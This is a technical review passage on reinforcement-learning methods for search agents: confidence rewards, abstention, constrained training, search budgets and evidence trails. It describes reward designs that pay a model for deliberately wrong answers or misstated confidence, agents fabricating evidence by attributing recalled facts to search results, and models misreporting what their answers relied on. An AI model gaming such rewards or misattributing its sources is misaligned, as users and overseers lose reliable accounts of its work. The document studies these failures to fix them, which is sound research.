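A simple way to use confidence is to answer only when it is above a threshold t and abstain otherwise. By the earlier rule for harmful errors, this is the best policy when a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses t ÷ (1 − t) points.

The Brier reward is closely related to this rule, as He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, proved in October. Multiplying all the payoffs by 1 − t doesn't change the best decision. A right answer then earns 1 − t and a wrong one −t, so any answer earns correctness − t. A model with confidence q answers at every threshold up to q. Adding up its scores over all of these thresholds gives:

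q × correctness − q² ÷ 2

Twice this sum is 2q × correctness − q², which equals correctness − (q − correctness)², the RLCR reward. RLCR thus trains a model as if it served users with every possible threshold in equal numbers. It barely rewards progress on hard questions because an answer with a 5% chance of being right is useful only to the few users whose threshold is below 5%. A developer whose users all need at least 80% certainty would want a reward that ignores differences in confidence below 80%.

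He et al. trained models to follow a confidence threshold stated in the prompt. In an earlier attempt, the model had behaved the same at every threshold, which they attribute largely to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. If half the attempts at a question are right and half are wrong, this division makes the advantages +1 and −1 whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 (a threshold of 50%) or 9 (a threshold of 90%). It can also make a small penalty for searching act like a large one. He et al. removed the division and, as training progressed, scaled down the rewards at high thresholds to keep training stable.

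As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the 4-billion-weight model abstained on 49% of questions instead of 19%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%, still below the 90% threshold. Applying the same thresholds to an RLCR model's confidence gave a higher average score with 4 billion weights (0.235 compared with 0.214) and a lower one with 30 billion (0.236 compared with 0.261). Each result comes from a single training run, so neither method is clearly better.

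Neither method used search, and obscure facts remained a problem. On SimpleQA Verified, the 30-billion-parameter model got 8.3% right when it had to answer everything. When it could abstain, about 9% of the answers it gave were right on average, judging by its reported shortfall from the thresholds. It abstained more often but got hardly any better at choosing which questions to answer.

### Rewarding a search agent for abstaining

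In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter search agent with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a separate reward for abstaining. A fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining should in theory make the agent abstain only when its chance of being right is below 5%, but an agent trained from scratch abstained on 99.9% of questions and got none right.

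GRPO probably contributed to this collapse. If one of four attempts abstains and the other three are wrong, the abstention gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a lone right answer would get. Early in training, abstaining is much easier to learn than searching well.

The researchers' own method, AWA-RL (abstention-aware reinforcement learning), sets the reward separately for each question. They first measure how often an agent that never abstains gets the question right. Then:

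reward for abstaining = 1 − (success rate)^γ

The exponent γ, called the "courage" factor, controls how readily the agent answers. With γ = 1, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering when the chance of being right is below 50%. With γ = 0.2, that threshold drops to about 25%. Training also lowers the reward when the agent abstains more often than expected and raises it when the agent does so less often.

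The table shows averages over three question sets for an agent that first learned to search from 5,000 examples. Precision is the share of its answers that were right.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8% | 14.1% | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |
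| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% | 73.8% |

With γ = 0.2, the agent's share of wrong answers fell by 15.7 points and its share of right answers fell by 2.3 points. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 0.15 times as much harm as a right one does good. A fixed reward of 0.2 led to about the same share of wrong answers, but the share of right answers was four points lower. AWA-RL's advantage shrinks at more cautious settings. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, precision has to exceed 80% for answering to do more good than harm, and none of these agents reached that.

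AWA-RL also sets the wrong incentive when a search fails on a question that is usually easy. If the success rate is 90% and γ is 0.2, abstaining earns 0.02. An agent that finds nothing and has a 5% chance of guessing right still gets a higher expected reward by guessing, because the reward for abstaining depends on the question's usual success rate rather than on what the agent has just read.

### Habitual confidence values

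A reward can teach a model only about confidence values that it states during training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per math question from each of three reasoning models. All three mostly stated a few high confidence values, and gave values below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses. The researchers call this tendency the model's confidence prior.

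They prove that such habits slow learning. For each possible confidence value, the update to the model's preference for that value is proportional to:

probability of stating the value × (its expected reward − the average expected reward)

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right but nearly always states 95%. Stating 30% would earn about 0.42 more reward. But if the model states 30% only once in a thousand attempts, the training update is about 0.0004. If it stated 30% half the time and 95% the other half, the update would be about 0.11, or 250 times as large.

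When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The model lowered its average confidence by shifting among a few familiar values, without getting better at recognizing its errors. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of math problems than on an easier set, while its confidence was only 9.7% lower. He and colleagues found that their RLCR model stated only multiples of 10%. A similar tendency to fall back on familiar values could explain why Xuan and colleagues' search agents rarely appear to state anything other than 0% or 100%, although nobody has tested this.

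The problem may depend on the starting model. Damani and colleagues did raise AUROC with RLCR, starting from a base model without reasoning training. Their HotpotQA questions were also often missing the paragraphs needed for the answer, which gave the model a visible cue.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each one a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own correctness (0% or 100%). If 30% of the responses are right, each right one gets a target of 65% and each wrong one 15%, so the average target still matches the 30% success rate. The researchers then train on equal numbers of responses for every target value, because 61% of the targets would otherwise be exactly 0% or 100%. The model learns reasoning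 only from the right responses, though it also learns to state low confidence in the wrong ones.

Across 16 sets of math and general reasoning questions, this step improved both calibration and AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods tested, with similar accuracy. For a search agent, the success rate would also depend on the search engine, so the targets would have to come from attempts that used the same engine as the finished agent.

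## What does constrained reinforcement learning change?

Constrained reinforcement learning lets a developer set a target, such as 90% reliability, and adjusts the weight of a penalty during training to move the model toward that target. With a fixed weight, the developer has to find a good value by trial and error. In Xuan and colleagues' experiment, a Brier penalty with a weight of 1 almost halved a small search agent's accuracy, while a weight of 1/3 did not.

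The main application of constrained reinforcement learning to web search so far is an agent called Deliberative Searcher. It rarely gives a wrong answer with high confidence, but the smaller version achieves this largely by seldom stating high confidence.

### The constrained problem

A constrained problem has the form:

maximize R, subject to U ≥ a

Here R is the expected reward, U is the quantity under constraint and a is its target. Suppose R is accuracy and U is reliability, the share of answers that are either right and certain or wrong and unsure. The Lagrangian combines them:

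L = R + λ × (U − a)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is a weight that can't be negative. Training alternates between two updates. It first improves the model for the current λ, using R + λ × U as an ordinary reward. It then raises λ if U is below the target and lowers it if U is above:

new λ = λ − η × (U − a), or 0 if this is negative

The step size η controls how fast λ changes.

Suppose the target is 0.9, η is 0.1, and the model can follow only two policies. Policy A always expresses certainty and is right 60% of the time, so its reliability is also 0.6. Policy B gives up on the harder questions and is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence always matches whether it is right, so its reliability is 1.

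| λ | L for policy A | L for policy B | Better policy | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 | A | 0.03 |
| 0.03 | 0.591 | 0.403 | A | 0.06 |
| 0.48 | 0.456 | 0.448 | A | 0.51 |
| 0.51 | 0.447 | 0.451 | B | 0.50 |

From then on, λ stays close to 0.5. Policy A raises it by 0.03 per step and policy B lowers it by 0.01, so the model follows B about three quarters of the time. Over these steps, its reliability averages 0.9 and its accuracy averages 45%, the highest accuracy any mix of the two policies can reach while meeting the target.

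A fixed weight alone can't produce this result. Training leads to policy A if the weight is below 0.5, which misses the target, and to policy B if it is above 0.5, which gives up more accuracy than necessary. Constrained training has a similar weakness, because the model at the last step also follows either A or B, and only the average over many steps meets the target exactly. Real models have many policies between these extremes, so the problem is less severe, but a developer still has to check the finished model.

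### What the strong-duality theorem promises

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that adjusting λ can in principle find the best achievable reward. For any λ, the highest possible value of L is at least as high as the best reward that meets the constraint. The lowest of these upper bounds is the solution of the "dual problem". In the example, it is 0.45, at λ = 0.5, and the best mix achieves the same reward. They proved that the lowest bound always equals the best reward that meets the constraint if the rewards are bounded and at least one policy meets the constraint with room to spare.

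This is surprising because reward isn't a concave function of the policy, and the two values can differ in non-concave problems. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the same point. The proof works because policies can be mixed, so for any two policies, some third policy has the average of their rewards and the average of their constraint values. The set of achievable combinations is therefore convex, without inward curves that a weighted sum would miss.

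The guarantee is weaker for a neural network. It requires a network that can approximate every possible policy, and the remaining gap can grow in proportion to the network's approximation error. The bound on the gap also grows without limit as the discount on later rewards disappears, and Deliberative Searcher's objective has no discount.

Training must also find a nearly optimal policy for each value of λ. Paternain and colleagues tested this with a simulated agent that had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap vanished when they computed the best policy for each λ exactly. It shrank more slowly when they took a single training step instead, and for that case the theory guarantees only that the gap ends up near zero. They caution that their results don't mean the problem can always be solved.

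The theorem also assumes a known type of environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a duality gap when the constraint must hold across a range of possible environments. A developer who wants an agent to stay reliable with any search engine faces this kind of problem.

### How Deliberative Searcher works

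Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Searcher*, applied constrained training to a search agent and presented the results at the ACL conference in July. The agent has five actions:

- **think:** reason about the question
- **search:** send a query and receive titles with very short abstracts
- **read:** open one of the documents in full
- **confidence:** state a whole number from 0 to 10
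- **answer:** give a final answer and a final confidence

In one example, the agent is asked how many more blocks the language model BERT base has than the original transformer. It finds that BERT base has 12 layers and states a confidence of 4. After an ambiguous search, it lowers its confidence to 2. It then reads that the original model has 6 layers and raises its confidence to 8, then to 9 after checking the figure for BERT. It correctly answers 6. The confidence reward depends only on the final confidence value, so the intermediate values have no training target of their own.

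If the response follows the required format, the reward is:

reward = 0.1 + 0.9 × correctness + λ × reliability

Otherwise it is 0. Reliability is 1 if the answer is right and the final confidence is at least 5, or if the answer is wrong and the confidence is below 5. In the other two cases it is 0. A language model judges whether the answer is right.

The researchers trained models with 7, 70 and 72 billion weights using GRPO, with five attempts per question. The training questions came from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, and the models searched an offline copy of Wikipedia. The researchers tested the models on these three sets and on two harder ones, GAIA and xbench-deepsearch, for which the models searched Google. Training took about 20 hours on 8 GPUs for the smallest model and 60 hours on 64 GPUs for the largest.

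The target for reliability was 0.9. The multiplier started at 0.01 and changed by a factor instead of a fixed amount:

new λ = λ × e^(0.1 × (0.9 − reliability))

At a reliability of 0.5, each step raises λ by about 4%, so λ takes 58 steps to rise from 0.01 to 0.1.

The table shows averages over the five question sets. The false-certain rate here counts wrong answers with a confidence of 5 or more.

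| Model | Accuracy | Reliability | False-certain rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 21% | 0.52 | 48% |
| Search-R1, 7B | 24% | 0.49 | 49% |
| R1-Searcher, 7B | 34% | 0.46 | 54% |
| Deliberative Searcher, 7B | 35% | 0.75 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, untrained | 31% | 0.58 | 41% |
| Deliberative Searcher, 72B | 48% | 0.75 | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 0.73 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 0.75 | 24% |

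The headline result is the fall from 54% to 2%. The 54% is for R1-Searcher, the most accurate of the other 7-billion-weight agents. Its developers trained it to search but not to state its confidence. In Yin and colleagues' own figures, the 72-billion-weight model was less reliable on 2WikiMultiHopQA than GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 (0.73, compared with 0.81 to 0.89), although they write that it matched or exceeded the reliability of the closed models on every question set.

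### How often is the model certain?

A model that always states a confidence of 0 has a false-certain rate of zero, so a low rate means little unless the model is also certain about a useful number of right answers. That number can be calculated from the published figures. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the 7-billion-weight model was right 55% of the time and wrong 45%. Its false-certain rate was 3%, so 42% of its answers were wrong and unsure. Subtracting that 42% from its reliability of 59% leaves 17% that were right and certain. The model was therefore certain about only 20% of its answers, including the 3% that were wrong.

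The next table gives the results of the same calculation for each set. They may be off by about two percentage points because the published figures are rounded. The figures in brackets are the best reliability a model of equal accuracy could get by always being certain or always being unsure.

| Question set | 7B: right | 7B: certain | 7B: reliability | 72B: right | 72B: certain | 72B: reliability |
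|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 62% | 37% | 0.65 (0.62) | 67% | 63% | 0.76 (0.67) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 55% | 20% | 0.59 (0.55) | 64% | 45% | 0.73 (0.64) |
| MuSiQue | 29% | 7% | 0.74 (0.71) | 37% | 36% | 0.71 (0.63) |
| GAIA | 15% | 6% | 0.89 (0.85) | 35% | 25% | 0.78 (0.65) |
| xbench-deepsearch | 15% | 3% | 0.86 (0.85) | 35% | 30% | 0.77 (0.65) |

The smaller model has its highest reliability on GAIA, at 0.89, but a model with the same accuracy that was always unsure would score 0.85. On each of the five sets, the smaller model's reliability is only 1 to 4 points higher than it would be with constant confidence. The larger model's is 8 to 13 points higher, so its confidence is much more informative, even though the two models have the same average reliability.

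The smaller model could still be useful to someone who acts only on its certain answers. Per 100 questions, these include about 12 right answers and 2 wrong ones, compared with 33 right and 54 wrong for R1-Searcher. Giving up 21 right answers to avoid 51 or 52 wrong ones is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 0.4 times the benefit of a right one.

Training seems to have mainly changed how cautious the models were. Yin and colleagues gave untrained models the same documents that Deliberative Searcher had retrieved, so better searching couldn't explain a difference in confidence. On the three Wikipedia-based sets, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model was wrong and certain 41% of the time, compared with 5% for the trained one.

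The result for the larger model is less favourable. Its false-certain rate was 9%, compared with 23% for its untrained counterpart, but their reliabilities were almost the same, at 0.73 and 0.74. By the calculation above, the trained model was right but unsure on 18% of questions and the untrained one on 3%, so training had replaced one kind of misjudgement with the other. Training did raise accuracy from 47% to 56%, and on GAIA and xbench-deepsearch it raised reliability from 0.70 to 0.78.

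### Why the reward teaches only one bit

The reliability reward can't teach a model to state a probability. If the answer has a probability p of being right, stating a confidence of 5 or more earns an expected reliability of p, and stating less than 5 earns 1 − p. The model should therefore state at least 5 when p is above 50% and less than 5 when p is below 50%. A confidence of 5 earns as much as a confidence of 10, so the reward doesn't train the model to distinguish a 51% chance from a 99% chance.

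The researchers also tried a continuous version, which subtracts the distance between confidence and outcome:

reliability = 1 − |q − correctness|

Here q is the stated confidence divided by 10. A right answer earns q and a wrong one earns 1 − q, so the expected reward is:

p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) = (1 − p) + q × (2p − 1)

This is a straight line in q. It rises if p is above 50%, so the best confidence to state is 100%, and falls if p is below 50%, so the best is 0%. With a 70% chance of being right, the model earns 0.58 by stating 70% and 0.70 by stating 100%. The Brier penalty avoids this incentive to misstate confidence because it is a proper scoring rule. In the experiments, the continuous version performed about the same as the original, with an average reliability of 0.74 and a false-certain rate of 3%.

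### When the multiplier grows too large

A large multiplier can reward a model for getting worse. If the model always picks the better side of the confidence threshold, its expected reward is:

- above 50%: 0.1 + 0.9 × p + λ × p
- below 50%: 0.1 + 0.9 × p + λ × (1 − p)

When p is below 50%, the expected reward changes by 0.9 − λ times the change in p. If λ is greater than 0.9, the model gets a higher reward by being right less often on these questions, because a wrong answer with low confidence counts as fully reliable. At λ = 1.8, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets a reward of 1.9. An honest attempt has a higher expected reward only if its chance of being right is above two thirds.

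The incentive to improve on hard questions is already weak before λ reaches 0.9. At λ = 0.8, raising the chance of being right from 10% to 40% adds only 0.03 to the reward, while raising it from 60% to 90% adds 0.51.

The constraint doesn't prevent this, since a model that answers every question wrongly with a confidence of 0 has perfect reliability. The theorem also requires that some policy meet the target with a margin, and this policy does.

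Yin and colleagues plot the multiplier during training but don't state its final value. At a reliability of 0.6, the multiplier would take 150 steps to rise from its starting value of 0.01 to 0.9. The finished 7-billion-weight model's reliability was between 0.59 and 0.74 on test questions from the three training datasets. If its reliability was similar during training, the multiplier was still rising when training ended.

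The model's accuracy suggests that it didn't give up often. It was more accurate than the other 7-billion-weight agents on all three training datasets, although R1-Searcher scored higher on GAIA (20% to 15%) and xbench-deepsearch (17% to 15%). A developer could rule out the perverse incentive by capping λ at 0.9. The model might then never reach the target, but the developer would easily notice that.

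The researchers compared their adaptive multiplier, λ, with a fixed weight of 0.1. Around step 100, the model trained with the fixed weight began to state low confidence every time. The adaptive method can correct this. If a model is always unsure but right half the time, its reliability is 0.5, so λ rises and increases the reward for being certain about right answers. However, on a set where the model is right only 10% of the time, being always unsure already meets the target.

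The researchers compared the adaptive multiplier with only one fixed weight. They acknowledge that another weight might work for a particular model, but argue that a target transfers between models more easily than a weight does, and they did use the same settings for all three models. However, the multiplier also started at a tenth of the fixed weight, which gave the model time to learn to answer before confidence mattered much. In SAAS, Tang and colleagues found that delaying the penalty helped without any multiplier, so a fixed schedule might have worked here too.

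GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which may also limit the effect of the multiplier λ. When all five attempts at a question are wrong, their rewards differ only in the λ term, and the division cancels λ. If the model was certain in one attempt and unsure in the other four, the certain attempt gets an advantage of −2 whether λ is 0.01 or 1. So λ matters only on questions with both right and wrong attempts.

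### Confidence-weighted voting

Stated confidence can also help combine several attempts at a question. Yin and colleagues add up the confidence behind each answer and pick the answer with the highest total. If three attempts give "Houston" with a confidence of 2 each and one gives "McComb" with a confidence of 9, their method picks McComb, 9 to 6, while a majority vote would pick Houston.

| Model | Majority vote, 16 attempts | Weighted vote, 16 attempts | Attempts the weighted vote needs to match the majority vote of 16 |
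|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 53.2% | 55.1% | 6 |
| 72B | 61.1% | 62.0% | 4 |

Needing 4 attempts instead of 16 is a large saving, but accuracy improves only slightly with the same number of attempts. For the larger model, the weighted vote with 16 attempts is 0.9 points better than the majority vote. Most of the benefit of repeated attempts evidently comes early, so a small improvement in the vote can replace many attempts.

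The researchers justify using the raw numbers as weights by saying that training calibrates them. But the reward doesn't calibrate them above the threshold, where nothing in it makes a 10 more reliable than a 5. The vote can still work, because it only needs right answers to have higher confidence on average than wrong ones. The researchers also suggest that confidence could direct extra attempts to uncertain questions, but this experiment used the same number of attempts for every question. BrowseConf, described earlier, does stop early when the model is confident.

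### Constraints and rewards for limiting searches

A constraint can also limit an agent's resource use. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Any Budget*, trained a search agent, AnySearch, to work with whatever search limit the user sets. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, compared rewards for keeping agents within a budget. Wang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *When Should an Agent Refresh?*, trained a controller that decides when an agent should update its selection of relevant text. Only some of these methods use a true constraint with a learned multiplier. The others use shaped rewards, which add a bonus or penalty with a formula the developer chooses in advance.

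| Method | Limit | How training handles it |
|---|---|---|
| AnySearch | Searches per question | A hard cap, plus a shaped reward for unused searches |
| Most rewards in Lamb and colleagues' comparison | Steps, tool calls or tokens per task | Shaped rewards |
| Rate and Dual, from the same comparison | Overspending on at most 5% of attempts at each budget | True constraints, with a cap on the multiplier |
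| Refresh controller | Average computing cost | A true constraint, with a check on separate tasks |

In AnySearch, Sun and colleagues formulate a constrained problem, but the program enforces the limit by refusing further searches, so there is no multiplier. Training starts with a limit of five searches and lowers it to one over 100 steps. During this phase, the agent sees after each turn how many searches remain, and a prompt tells it to consider whether another is worthwhile. The running count and the prompt are then removed, and the agent sees only the total at the start. Training now uses every limit from one to five, but more often those at which accuracy lags.

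The shaped reward gives right answers a bonus:

bonus = share of the budget left unused × efficiency relative to other right attempts

With a budget of five searches, two attempts might both answer correctly, one using one search and the other using three. The first leaves 80% of the budget unused and has an efficiency factor of 1, so its bonus is 0.8. The second has an efficiency factor close to 0, so its bonus is about 0. The weight of the bonus is proportional to the share of attempts that answer correctly, so it has little effect on hard questions. A true limit of five searches would treat both attempts the same, whereas this bonus discourages searches the user has already allowed.

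With a limit of five searches, the Qwen2.5-7B version of AnySearch answered 43.1% of questions correctly across seven datasets, compared with 39.7% for Search-R1 and 40.3% for StepSearch, the best competitor. Sun and colleagues also report correct answers per search, which implies that on HotpotQA, with a limit of six, AnySearch averaged about 1.1 searches per question and Search-R1 about 1.8. Both agents typically searched far less than the limit allowed, so this comparison is better evidence about the bonus than about obeying a limit.

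Tighter search limits are a better test. On Bamboogle, a small set of questions that require combining several facts, AnySearch scored about 38% with three searches, compared with 34% for Search-R1. AnySearch's accuracy kept rising slightly up to eight searches, although its training had never allowed more than five.

The bonus didn't reduce accuracy, unlike the simple search penalty in Lin and colleagues' experiment. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a 4-billion-parameter model searched less with the bonus and was right 37.5% of the time, compared with 34.8% without it. Accuracy was 35.4% when the bonus had its maximum weight on every question, which suggests that lowering the weight on hard questions helped.

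Lamb and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Oxford, studied agents on tasks in simulated apps and a simple grid world, not on web search. The agents see their remaining budget after every turn. A method called Rate trains them to succeed as often as possible while exceeding each budget on at most 5% of attempts. Each budget needs its own limit because an average across budgets can hide failures. With six budgets, an agent could exceed the tightest one on 30% of attempts, never exceed the others, and still average 5%.

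Each budget has its own multiplier, which acts as a price for overspending. For the 9-billion-weight model, the price changes after each update by:

0.06 × (overspending rate − 0.05)

The Lagrange multiplier rises by 0.024 per update if the agent exceeds its budget 45% of the time, but falls by only 0.003 per update if the agent never exceeds it. Dual, which combines this multiplier with a penalty for the size of the excess, caps the multiplier at 0.5. Falling from 0.5 to zero would take 167 updates, but training lasted only 120, so an early rise could leave the multiplier too high for the rest of training.

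The caps ensure that a success over budget never earns less reward than a failure within it. Deliberative Searcher lacks this kind of protection. But the caps also mean that an agent can keep exceeding its budget once its penalty reaches the maximum, and Lamb and colleagues don't claim that their agents meet the 5% limit. They recommend a hard cutoff wherever a budget is strict.

The learned penalty alone didn't work especially well. Compared with the best method at the same budget, the rate of success within budget was on average 2.9 percentage points lower for Dual, 7.5 lower for Rate and 3.3 lower for Gate, a simple shaped reward that counts a success only if it stays within budget. Most methods had only one training run, so the difference between Dual and Gate may be due to chance.

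Rate's penalty can stop working at tight budgets. If every attempt in a group exceeds the budget, each receives the same penalty, and subtracting the group average cancels it. Dual can still favor attempts that exceed the budget by less. The researchers also dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation because it changes the direction of the update, which would stop training from following the Lagrangian.

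**A limit on refreshing evidence.** In the third experiment, the evidence is text the agent has already read, such as code, error messages and test results. To save computation, the agent attends to only a selection of this text. Before each stretch of work, the controller chooses how many of the model's 36 layers should update, or refresh, that selection. It maximizes task success while keeping average computation at or below 50% of what refreshing every layer would require. A multiplier sets the penalty for computation, rising when a batch of tasks uses more than the limit and falling when it uses less.

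On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, the controller solved 32.4% of tasks, compared with 27.0% for a fixed schedule that used similar compute. Varying the number of refreshed layers without regard to the agent's situation also solved 27.0%, so the gain came from refreshing at the right times. In one case, the controller went from refreshing 3 layers to refreshing 18 after a test returned a new error. Nobody has yet shown that the same method can learn when a web search is worthwhile.

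The constraint applies only to the average, so the cost of a single task can be far above the limit. The average can also miss the target. On the final tasks it was 52.4%, within the 53% the researchers tolerated. They therefore tested each controller on separate tasks before choosing one, and used a fixed schedule if none met the cost limit. This happened with one small model, whose cost never fell below 59%. The 7- and 72-billion-weight versions of Deliberative Searcher would have failed a similar check, because neither reached its reliability target of 0.9 on any of the five question sets.

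## How is an evidence trail for an answer produced?

An evidence trail links an answer's claims to the sources and steps behind them, so a reader can check the answer instead of relying on the model's stated confidence. It can contain a log of the agent's searches and the pages it opened, the citations in the answer, and links from each claim to the passage that supports it.

### One answer, three records

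In *SOAR*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a case where the three records would disagree. They asked a Search-R1 agent where the United States and France signed the Louisiana Purchase in 1803. The agent searched once and received three passages. One gave the price, another the date of the treaty (April 30), and the third the date the Senate ratified it (October 20). The agent wrote that it knew from the search results that the signing took place in Paris. That is correct, but none of the passages mentioned Paris.

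Suppose the agent had written a short answer with citations: "The United States and France signed the Louisiana Purchase in Paris on April 30, 1803 [2]. The Senate ratified it on October 20 [3]." The trail for this invented answer would contain:

| Record | Content |
|---|---|
| Log | One search for the place of signing, which returned passages 1, 2 and 3 |
| Citations | First sentence: passage 2. Second sentence: passage 3 |
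| Claim links | Signed on April 30: passage 2. Signed in Paris: no passage. Ratified on October 20: passage 3 |

The log is complete, and both citations point to real passages on the right subject. Only the claim links show that "Paris" has no supporting passage and apparently came from the model's memory.

The log still contains information that the other records lack. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) studied agents that search a network of linked entities and found that entities an agent visited but did not cite could still affect its answer. But something that influences an answer does not necessarily justify it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without providing any valid support for it.

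*TRACER* (2026) links each sentence of an answer to its evidence through a record that identifies the tool call, the relevant part of its output, and whether the sentence quotes that part, condenses it or draws an inference from it. But a model wrote these records afterwards, with the correct answer in its input, so they can show what supports a sentence but not how the original agent arrived at it.

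### Three ways to make a citation

*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers on text generation with evidence. Most of the systems cited whole documents or paragraphs, and only 12% cited individual sentences. How a system makes its citations determines what a program can guarantee about them.

| Method | What a program can guarantee | What remains uncertain |
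|---|---|---|
| The model writes citations along with the answer | The cited passage was in the model's input | Whether the passage supports the claim, and whether the model used it |
| A second step matches finished claims to passages | The matching method selected this passage for this claim | Whether the match is right, and whether the model ever read the passage |
| The model supplies a quotation for each claim | The quoted words appear in the source | Whether they support the whole claim |

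Even the first guarantee requires a check, because a model can write a citation number that matches no passage. Matching claims to sources afterwards can produce a citation that supports the claim but isn't where the agent learned it. For example, a later search could easily find a page that names Paris. The reader could use that page to verify the claim, but would wrongly infer from the trail that the agent had learned it there.

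Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the first two methods, mostly with one 8-billion-weight model. Attaching citations afterwards generally covered more of the expected sources, while writing them with the answer could be more precise. On FEVER, a set of claims to verify, coverage was 74% for citations attached afterwards and 27% for those written with the answer. The size of the trade-off is uncertain because the paper also reports 94% correctness for citations written with the answer, which is inconsistent with 27% coverage. The paper defines correctness as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and defines recall in a way equivalent to coverage, so correctness could not exceed 43%.

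Quotations are the easiest evidence to check automatically. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models support medical claims with exact quotes, and a program confirmed that the words appeared in the cited section. Claude Opus 5 supplied such quotes for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. A second search through the same sections raised that share to 85.1%, so the model had usually read enough evidence but quoted too little of it.

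### Support and reliance

A passage can support a claim even if the model would have written the same thing without it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a document because it agrees. The citation is correct, but the answer didn't come from the document. This matters little to a reader who only wants to verify the capital, but more to someone investigating why an agent made a mistake or whether a false page could have changed its answer.

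Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model can be made to cite a different passage. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model five passages and had it end each sentence of its answer with one citation. They then copied four words from a sentence in the answer to the end of a passage the model had not cited for that sentence, and ran the model again.

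In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article was still available. Across three question sets based on Wikipedia, the model switched its citation to the text with the planted words in about 13% of cases. On a fourth set, based on other web pages, it did so in 3% of cases.

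These figures do not measure reliance directly. The altered passage contains some of the claim's words, so a model might cite it just because it was told to use the passages, as Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge. A citation that stays the same is also weak evidence of reliance, since a model can answer from memory and cite the same passage every time.

Removing a source and asking again is a more direct test. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) count a source as influential if the model gives the answer the source suggests, but gives that answer at most once in four attempts when the source is removed. They asked eleven leading models what their answers relied on. Nine of the models credited a user's suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it was influential. GPT-5.5 did so in 55%, but it also credited the suggestion in 23% of the cases where it had made no difference.

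The researchers then trained open models on the models' own responses, changing only the final statement to match the result of the removal test. They measured balanced accuracy across influential and non-influential sources. For user suggestions, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.49, about chance, to 0.86. For passages written to argue for a wrong answer, which are closer to misleading search results, it improved from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84.

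Removing one source at a time can fail to show that the model relied on its sources when several of them agree. If three pages give the same date, the answer stays the same without any one of them, so none counts as influential even if the model learned the date from them. Removing all three together solves this problem and also tests whether the model needed to search. If the answer still doesn't change, the model could have answered from memory.

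### SOAR and evidence fabrication

A reward for the right answer doesn't depend on the evidence trail. An attempt that finds a page naming Paris and an attempt that recalls Paris but attributes it to the search results both earn 1, so GRPO reinforces both equally. Khan and Bhuyan compared three search agents, trained mainly on answer correctness, with the model they all started from. None of the agents had significantly more stable citations than that model, and one agent's were slightly less stable on one question set. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of seven points, but it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search.

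SOAR tries to reduce evidence fabrication, in which an agent's reasoning has no basis in the information it received. The paper's abstract describes this as inventing a wrong answer, but the measurement also includes right answers. GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether the reasoning or the answer depended on facts in the information the agent received. People checked 200 of its judgements and agreed with 197.

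The table shows how often 3-billion-weight agents fabricated evidence.

| Agent | Right answers | Wrong answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 7.6% | 24.1% | 16.1% |
| SOAR without the source reward | 2.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% |
| SOAR | 1.3% | 6.9% | 4.1% |

SOAR separates what the model remembers from what it finds. At each search, a separate prompt shows the model only the query and asks it to list relevant facts from memory. The agent then receives these facts and the search results under different labels. Before answering, it has to state whether it is using internal or external information. The reward, before normalization, is:

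reward = correctness + 0.2 × correct format + 0.1 × source match

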